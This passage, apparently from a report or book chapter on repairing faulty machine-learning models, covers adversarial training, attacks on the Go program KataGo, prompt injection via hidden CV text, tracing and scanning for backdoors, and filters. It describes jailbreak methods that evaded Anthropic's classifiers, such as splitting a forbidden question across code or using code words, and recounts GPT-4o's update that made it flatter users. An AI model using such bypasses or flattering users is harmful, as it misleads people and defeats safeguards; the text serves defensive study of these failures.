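The two explanations are largely compatible, since one describes how a small change has a large effect and the other describes what the change alters. But they lead to different expectations about whether a remedy will reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. If fragile patterns carry real information, a model that ignores them should do worse on those inputs. The linear explanation doesn't require such a loss, and when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on crafted digits, its error rate on ordinary digits fell slightly, from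 0.94% to 0.84%. With harder images, this kind of training has usually reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts crafted inputs into the training data with their correct answers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

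Here θ stands for all the weights, f_θ(x + δ) is the model's prediction for the altered image, and L is the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as those that shift each colour value by at most 8/255. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the developer chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

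Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training procedure approximates it. For each image, it starts from a small random change and calculates which way to move each colour value to raise the loss. It moves them all slightly, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats from the calculation. It then updates the weights using the altered image and the correct label. Mądry and colleagues took seven of these steps for every update on CIFAR-10. Ten are now common, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that ten steps make each round of training take nine times as much computation.

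Altering the training images in a single step would take much less computation, but it can make a network only appear to be fixed. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large one-step changes, the networks adapted to that narrow set of altered images. They did poorly on ordinary images and did not resist attacks that took several steps. A developer who tested such a network only with the attack used in training would conclude that it was safe. Some small networks trained against the stronger, multi-step attack ended up giving the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task well from ordinary images.

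The formula is attractive because it covers a whole class of attacks instead of a list of known ones. If the loss on an image is low for every change in S, then no change in S can make the model misclassify it. In practice, the procedure checks only the changes it finds, so a better search may find others. The formula also doesn't cover changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits lost accuracy sharply once the changes were somewhat larger than those in its training, although it resisted some changes they measured in a different way. The stickers that misled a road-sign classifier also exceed a limit of 8/255, because they alter a few pixels completely and leave the rest alone.

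Mądry and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of ordinary images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under their 20-step attack, the adversarially trained version classified 45.8% correctly, a result they called significant but "still far from satisfactory".

### How far image models have come

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if somebody reports a stronger attack on it. Scores at the 8/255 limit have risen since 2017 but still leave room for improvement. RobustBench keeps a separate ranking for CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes.

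| Test images and model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training as of 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, top of the leaderboard | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The first and third rows differ by barely one percentage point in ordinary accuracy, which understates the loss from adversarial training because the undefended network in the first row is old and the top model trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made fairer comparisons for 186 adversarially trained models. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model he found gets 99.5% of images right, and the ten most robust models trail it by 5.85 points on average. Where he could compare a defended model with an undefended one of exactly the same design,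 the average loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points, depending on the images and the type of attack.

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the average loss was 8.5 points. The 30 defended models in that group averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack, even though the attacker could change each colour value by only 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports one model that did better, correctly classifying 75.0% of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs without an attack and 53.6% with one.

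The accuracy losses are consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' view that robust models give up useful information, but they may have another cause. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting attacks takes a larger network than classifying ordinary images does, so a network of fixed size may lose accuracy because it has more to learn.

Larger networks and more training data improve accuracy under attack only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train the top CIFAR-10 model. They predict from smaller runs that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That is a long extrapolation, but scaling up would be an impractical fix even if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

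They also tested people on the altered images in a small study, and estimate that human accuracy levels off near 90% too. In about one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that is right, the last tenth of the benchmark reflects a fault in the test, and a score of 73.71% is closer to human performance than it looks.

A defence can make standard attacks such as AutoAttack less effective without making the model harder to fool, as the second-ranked model on the leaderboard shows. Its developers took the top model and added a component that suppresses small variations inside the network. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack designed with the new component in mind reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy of the model without the component.

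Defences often prove weaker than first reported. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that introduced the leaderboard of the same name, reports that AutoAttack produced worse results for almost all defences than their inventors had published. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 now have less than 2% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 list. Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many published ones, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows how hard someone tried to break the model.

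### Retraining a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a cleaner test of whether a developer can retrain a model against successive attacks until none are left. Two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Programs play far better than any person, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the game does not require a program to give up ordinary playing strength to become more robust.

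*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo evaluates as safe when it is in danger. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo. One of the researchers learned the same strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

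KataGo's developer began retraining the program against this attack in December 2022. At first 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions with such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the December 2023 version (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

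One of these attackers still used rings, in a modified form, and won 65% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move. Another used a quite different method, leading KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a situation where the rules then stopped it from making the recapture it expected. This second attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, which is well above the number KataGo needs to be superhuman. It was trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo. It won less often when KataGo searched further.

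In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. Retraining had helped, since 56% is well below 97% and KataGo had to be attacked in a new way each time, but it had not removed the weakness.

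To test whether the developer had used too few examples, Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo themselves in nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the attacker was then trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat every attacker it had practised against. But the attacker from the last round, which it had not yet practised against, won 42% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Training that attacker took about a quarter of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

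They also trained a new attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo. This attacker also used a ring. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo real protection against an attacker trained with little computing, but only when KataGo had enough time to search.

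The last defence was to change the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reached the level of top human players, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5%. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

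The rings look much alike to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. The retrained programs, however, seem to have learned one shape at a time. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to fix a model by adding each newly discovered failure to its training data, because the model may learn the examples without learning what they have in common.

Tseng and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. Defending against an attack that stays the same took little computing, so training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might cover everything. Producing that collection is difficult. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The attackers could also query KataGo's network as often as they liked, which the operator of an online service could prevent.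 But a human expert could carry out several of the strategies by hand once an attacker had found them, so restricting access protects a program only until somebody publishes a winning game.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Attacking a language model often requires no mathematics. A job candidate can hide a command in a CV using ordinary text. Developers mark where their instructions end and the CV begins, but these marks are tokens like any others. Whether the model treats text in the CV as a command or as something to read depends on what it learned in training.

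Sometimes the task itself makes it hard to separate instructions from data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to handle the morning's email, and a colleague has written asking for the latest sales figures. Sending them may be what the user wants. If a stranger asks for the same figures in the same words, sending them is a breach. A database never needs to execute a customer's name as a command, but an assistant that ignored every request in the text it reads would be of little use.

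Developers can train a model on examples of hidden commands that it should ignore. This is adversarial training applied to text, and it shares the weaknesses of the image and Go versions. It is also harder to specify, because an attacker can replace the whole message, so the developer can't write down a set of permitted changes, S, as they can for images. David C distrusts filters that block known phrases for a similar reason, since an attacker can reword a command in infinitely many ways. A good score on a collection of known injections, like KataGo's record against attackers it had already met, may therefore not carry over to new attacks.

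Such training can still be worth using, and so can other partial measures. David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking the data made injection harder, and filters on a model's inputs and outputs can stop some attacks. He objects to products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

He would rather treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can remove the confusion in ordinary software, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

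A simple rule for restricting what a model can do came out of an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email can't open the sales figures, because the stranger couldn't. The email may still fool the model into requesting the file, but ordinary code will block the request. Engineers can read, change and test that code, which restores much of what makes a database bug fixable.

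The rule limits what the assistant can do for its user whenever it handles outside text. It also doesn't protect the judgement the model was asked to make. A recruiter's system with no access to any other file can still give a bad candidate a high score if the hidden line in the CV works. David C advises developers to log what the model does, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may show up before one succeeds. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, he suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model.

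## Finding the fault and tracing it to the data that caused it

An engineer who learns that a model has failed should start by reproducing the failure. That takes the same version of the weights, the same settings and the exact input, including any file or web page the model read. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the engineer has to run the same prompt many times to measure how often it fails. A prompt might fail in 3 runs out of 100 or in every run, and without that rate nobody can tell later whether a repair has lowered it. Checking the ordinary code around the model is also worthwhile, because a program that resizes photographs wrongly can cause the same symptom even when the weights are sound, and an engineer can patch that program.

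### Poison, bias or a crafted input

Suppose a classifier misreads a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. The engineer can remove the sticker, put it on other signs, and test the same photographs on a second model that someone else trained on different data. If the sticker makes the first model read many kinds of sign as speed limits but doesn't affect the second, a backdoor is the likely cause. If the second model fails too, the sticker is more likely an adversarial input, because separately trained models often share the same fragile patterns. If the first model still misreads the stop sign without the sticker, along with many other worn or foreign signs, the engineer should suspect biased data and compare error rates between groups of signs. The engineer can also test an older checkpoint, because weights saved before the model trained on the poisoned data won't contain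 the backdoor but will usually already be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

None of these observations is conclusive. Two models trained on the same web pages can share a backdoor. If an attacker poisons the data to change the answer on a single photograph, there is no trigger to move around, so the failure looks like an ordinary mistake. Models also pick up triggers by accident. A model that has always seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these accidental triggers "natural Trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a programme on backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. The strongest evidence of poison is a set of training examples whose removal makes the failure go away,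 so the engineer has to look in the data.

### What an influence function estimates

The obvious way to find the responsible examples is to remove one, retrain, see whether the failure persists, and repeat for every other example. With a million examples that means a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result of each run from the finished model. For a training example z and a test case z′, the score is

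influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient on the training example z, which lists the rate ∂L/∂w for every weight. ∇L(z′) is the same list for the test case z′. H, the Hessian, measures how each of those rates changes as each weight changes, averaged over the training data. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse of H gives the direction and relative size of the shift in the weights if z were removed and training converged again. Multiplying by the test gradient converts that shift into a change in the loss on z′. Divided by the number of training examples, the score estimates how much the loss on z′ would rise without z. If the engineer enters the model's wrong answer as the label of z′, the examples that led the model to that answer should get high scores.

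For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and always predicts w. Its loss is ½(w − y)², and it has 100 training examples, of which 99 have the label 0 and one, the attacker's, has the label 10. Training sets w to the average label, 0.1. The gradient on the attacker's example is 0.1 − 10 = −9.9 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives a change in w of −9.9/100 = −0.099 when that example is removed. The true change is −0.1. Removing a clean example would change w by only about 0.001, in the other direction.

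In a network with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries, which makes it too large to store or invert, so engineers use approximations. The crudest leaves the Hessian out and compares the two gradients directly. A better one, K-FAC, builds an approximate Hessian from much smaller tables for each layer. Both still require a gradient for every training example that engineers want to score.

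Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* why the scores can be wrong even with an exact Hessian. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train networks that far. Retraining on identical data also gives somewhat different weights each time, and that variation can be much larger than the effect of one example. The formula can also miss the combined effect of a group of examples. If 250 documents planted a backdoor, removing one leaves 249, and the backdoor would probably still work. The correct score for each document could then be close to zero, even though together they caused the whole fault.

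### Tracing poison from one wrong answer

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) got better results by looking at how influence scores change. The method starts from one test image that the attack has affected. It gives that image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it, then recomputes the influence of every training image. The changes break the link between the test image and the poison, so the poisoned images lose influence each time, while clean images show no steady pattern. The method repeats this with several alterations and flags a training image if its influence drops sharply under nearly all of them.

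The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three attacks. Two of them gave images false labels, with one adding a small patch in the corner and the other a faint pattern across the image. The third, Witches' Brew, altered images slightly and left their labels correct. After the team deleted the flagged images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six combinations of attack and data set. With the next best methods, including the ordinary influence function, it was below 5% in three.

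The method flagged more clean images than poisoned ones, with only 2.1% to 37.3% of the flagged images actually poisoned. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-100, it found all 125 poisoned images at a precision of 2.9%, which means it flagged roughly 4,300 of the 50,000 training images. Deleting so many clean images does little harm when they are plentiful, but it could seriously damage a small group that the data barely covers. Using more affected test images improved precision, which rose from 49.0% with one test image to 67.2% with ten on a set of larger photographs with the patch attack.

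How much of the poison had to be removed depended on the attack. In Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet removing them cut the attack's success from 100% to 0%. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still worked every time, so the smaller group had done all the damage. With the faint pattern, nearly all the poison had to be removed before the model recovered. These were small image classifiers, and the method needs the complete training set and at least one known failure.

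### Tracing a language model's behaviour

Until recently, researchers who traced a language model's output to its training text had no sure way to check whether they were right. Sindlinger and colleagues created one by controlling the training text. They trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain grammatical pattern, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. A good tracing method should rank the removed sentences among those that most influenced the first model's answers. They did the same with sentences that supported particular facts.

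The results depended heavily on the subject. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the pattern. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the largest model's best figure was 30%, and for facts it was 35%. An ordinary keyword search got a perfect score on "himself". When the researchers traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top results mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, for instance Paris without France. These models were small by current standards and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

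Even deleting the sentences that supported a fact often failed to remove it from the model. In the Wikipedia model, accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. A backdoor with a nonsense trigger should be easier to trace, because the trigger appears nowhere else and a text search will find it once somebody knows it. A planted opinion about a car company is more like a fact, and a search could return thousands of honest documents about the company.

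Other researchers are trying to replace the formula. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model towards a given output and away from it, then measure which training samples it predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods on models with known training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces individual components inside a model to the data that formed them, and checks the result by changing the data.

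That last step is important because a high score can be misleading. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. A developer who blames a supplier's data based on one ranking can expect the supplier to dispute it with a ranking from another method.

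### Looking for a backdoor inside the model

Many teams can't trace a fault to its training data because they never had the data, but they can still examine the model. Its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, may look different when a trigger is present, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to spot the difference. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that did this with an AUROC above 99% on models with deliberately planted backdoors. This means that, given one triggered and one normal input, the probe scores the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers built the probes without knowing the trigger, but a probe can't detect a backdoor until somebody enters its trigger, so probes suit monitoring better than inspection.

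A probe can also test for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with 8 billion weights in which nine Latin tokens switch the output from English to French. About ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) jointly detected the trigger, and no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. Probes for the output language still classified the text as English well into the later layers. In similar models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's behavior, so finding a signal of the trigger may not locate the fault.

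Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. According to Reese and colleagues, it is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. It can also flag a clean model that was trained in an unusual way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that its detector flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual step size. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

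### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, though it takes much more computation than weight analysis. An inspector who has found a trigger can demonstrate the fault and search the training data for the trigger.

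*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner for language models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, and the scanner uses this to find the trigger. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. The model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable, change it sharply from the normal answer, and draw the model's attention away from the question. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates actually changes the model's behaviour.

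The researchers tested Microsoft's scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them produce one fixed sentence, and it detected 36. It also detected 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain year. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two earlier scanners detected fewer of the models with fixed-sentence backdoors, and fewer than their inventors had led the researchers to expect.

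The scanner needs only a rough match to the trigger, because parts of a trigger or slightly altered versions often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger.

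These figures need some care because the team had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors itself, and 13 clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 about once in 18 attempts. On a public site with 10,000 clean models, even a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends it as one component of a wider defence.

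If a trigger is a subject or a style, there is no fixed string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 samples drawn from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that memorised text helps much less with such triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the bad behaviour and tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

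The largest test so far is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The defender knows which behaviour to worry about and has the weights, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Methods that adjust a string step by step to provoke the bad behaviour never recovered the trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, adversarial inputs that get a model to drop its safety training whether or not it is poisoned. Trying some 24,000 single tokens and ranking them by how well they provoked the behaviour did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list. This shows that a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, but not how to find one that isn't on the list.

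An inspector without access to a model's weights can only send it prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two ways of doing this on six models. One fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt, and the other repeated the same prompt. The loop hit a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repetition. On clean models, the loop raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds, and repetition raised none in 1,200.

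### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an inspector tries 3,000 random prompts and sees no failures. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 prompts is about 5%. A higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, so an inspector who sees none can put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 prompts without a failure.

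The result applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000³, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token triggers. If only one works, the chance that 3,000 random three-token strings include it is about 1 in 40 billion. Testing every string at a thousand a second would take nearly 4,000 years. A model can therefore have a failure rate of practically zero on random prompts and fail every time an attacker uses the trigger. The inspector's best chance is a poorly made backdoor that any one token of the trigger sets off, because testing all 50,000 tokens at the same rate takes under a minute.

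The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If the engineer knows the trigger, testing 3,000 prompts that contain it can show that it now works on less than 0.1% of such prompts. Those tests provide almost no evidence about whether there is a second, undiscovered trigger or whether a slightly different string still works. Random prompts, like random noise on images, provide even less evidence about adversarial inputs.

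### Guarantees from a vote

A team that trains its own model can replace some of this testing with a proof. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every input. Each example's content determines which part it goes into, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move the others. The poisoned example can therefore affect only one model's vote, whatever trigger it introduces.

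Suppose a team divides the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 among 250 models. On one test photograph, 120 models vote "ship", 80 vote "truck", and the rest vote for other classes. Each poisoned example can at worst turn one "ship" vote into a "truck" vote, which narrows the gap by two. Nineteen poisoned examples leave the vote at 101 to 99, so the answer can't change. Twenty could produce a tie. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe against any number of added examples below

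(n₁ − n₂) / 2

Nobody has to find the poison or guess the trigger. But each model in this example learns ten classes from 200 photographs, about 20 of each, and will make many more mistakes than one that trains on all 50,000. Splitting the data into more parts reduces the share of votes each poisoned example can affect, but also leaves each model with less to learn from. The guarantee also varies by input. If the vote on a photograph is 101 to 99, a single poisoned example could force a tie.

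Nineteen examples is also few compared with the 500 poisoned images that Li and colleagues used in most of their attacks on CIFAR-10. A guarantee against 500 would take more than 1,000 models, all in agreement, each trained on fewer than 50 photographs. For a language model, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and a guarantee against that many would take more than 500 separately pretrained models. The vote doesn't protect against adversarial inputs either, since one crafted image can fool most of the models at once. The team also has to choose this design before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a scanner that can run on a model already in service without changing it, but it has no formal guarantees.

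## Containing the fault without correcting the model

A team that can reproduce a failure can often stop the harm the same day, long before it knows which training examples caused it. Suppose a support chatbot adds a link to a fraudulent website whenever a message contains a certain odd string. An engineer can write one line of ordinary code that rejects messages containing the string. The backdoor is still in the weights, but customers can no longer trigger it. If the line blocks harmless messages too, the engineer can delete it and return the system to its previous state.

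Changing the weights is slower and riskier than containing the fault, and many organisations can't do it. A company that rents a model through an online service has no access to the weights, but it controls what it sends to the model and what it shows to customers. If a fault is rare and does little damage, a permanent block may cost less than any repair.

### Withdrawing a model or going back a version

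Switching a model off is the quickest way to contain a fault, but it removes the most functionality. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with an additional filter. The suspension stopped the bypass completely, but it also stopped all legitimate use of the model for almost three weeks.

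Users lose much less if an older version can take over, as happened with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers and becomes more likely to give those that score well on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

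A calculation with invented figures shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.75 to 0.63. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.65, even though nobody has poisoned anything and the users have rated the answers honestly.

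OpenAI's tests before releasing the GPT-4o update had looked good, though none measured sycophancy and some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear from live use. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The previous version was available because each GPT-4o update is a newly trained set of weights, and the old set had been in service until that week.

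Rolling back the update also meant losing its improvements, such as fresher data. More work remained after the rollback, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists further changes to training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A rollback can remove only what the update introduced, so it won't remove a backdoor that dates from pretraining.

### Blocking an output

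In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both of whom are Black, as "gorillas". Google stopped the app from using the label. It later confirmed to WIRED that it was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a WIRED article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

The block was still in place eight years later. For The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), reporters searched 44 images and found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the images included all of these animals. The only primates the app found were lemurs. Two former employees told the newspaper that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people. A Google spokesman said the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh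 the risk of harm".

The block is defensible because few people need to search for gorillas, the insult was severe, and an app that never uses the label can't apply it to a person. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". With billions of users, even a rare error would affect somebody, so a retrained model would have to be almost perfect to be safer than the block.

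But the block also kept users from seeing whether Google had fixed the model. When reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a later image-search product, it didn't name the animal but returned photographs of other gorillas. This suggests that the software could recognise gorillas by then, and that the block may have outlasted the fault. Blocking a label in one product also doesn't protect other products. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, according to a person who worked at the company. Google fixed the problem before customers had access to the product.

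Lists of blocked words are too broad and easy to get round. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that the app refused to search his photos for "cannabis" or "joints", although cannabis is legal where he lives. He found the pictures by searching for "hemp". The article relies on his account alone, and Google hadn't yet commented.

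### Filters that judge meaning

A chatbot can word the same dangerous answer in many ways, so developers train a second model to judge what the text means. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built such filters to stop jailbreaks from extracting instructions for making weapons. The team begins with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

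A language model then writes sample questions and answers for each item. Software turns these into many more by translating them, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. The team fine-tunes one classifier on this material to check prompts and another to check answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token and cuts the answer off when the score gets too high. To cover a new danger, the team edits the list and retrains the classifiers without changing the main model.

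The first version was hard to beat but impractical. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their reports answered all ten, even with half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the filters also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and required 23.7% more computation. Those participants did not test this version, but in automated tests on chemical weapons it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

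Attackers got past the classifiers in two ways. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question across a computer program and told the model to assemble and answer it, so the input classifier received only harmless fragments. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so the answer looked innocent to a classifier that checked it without the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack but only to 49% with another, so attackers could probably find methods that reduce its capability less.

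Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. That took 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. A probe, which reads the activations that the main model has to compute anyway, screens all the traffic. For one open model with 27 billion weights, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Only exchanges that look suspicious to the probe, about 5.5% of the traffic, go to the larger classifier. The system then decides on a combined score:

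final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the parts tend to make different mistakes. The researchers compared four designs. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
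|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

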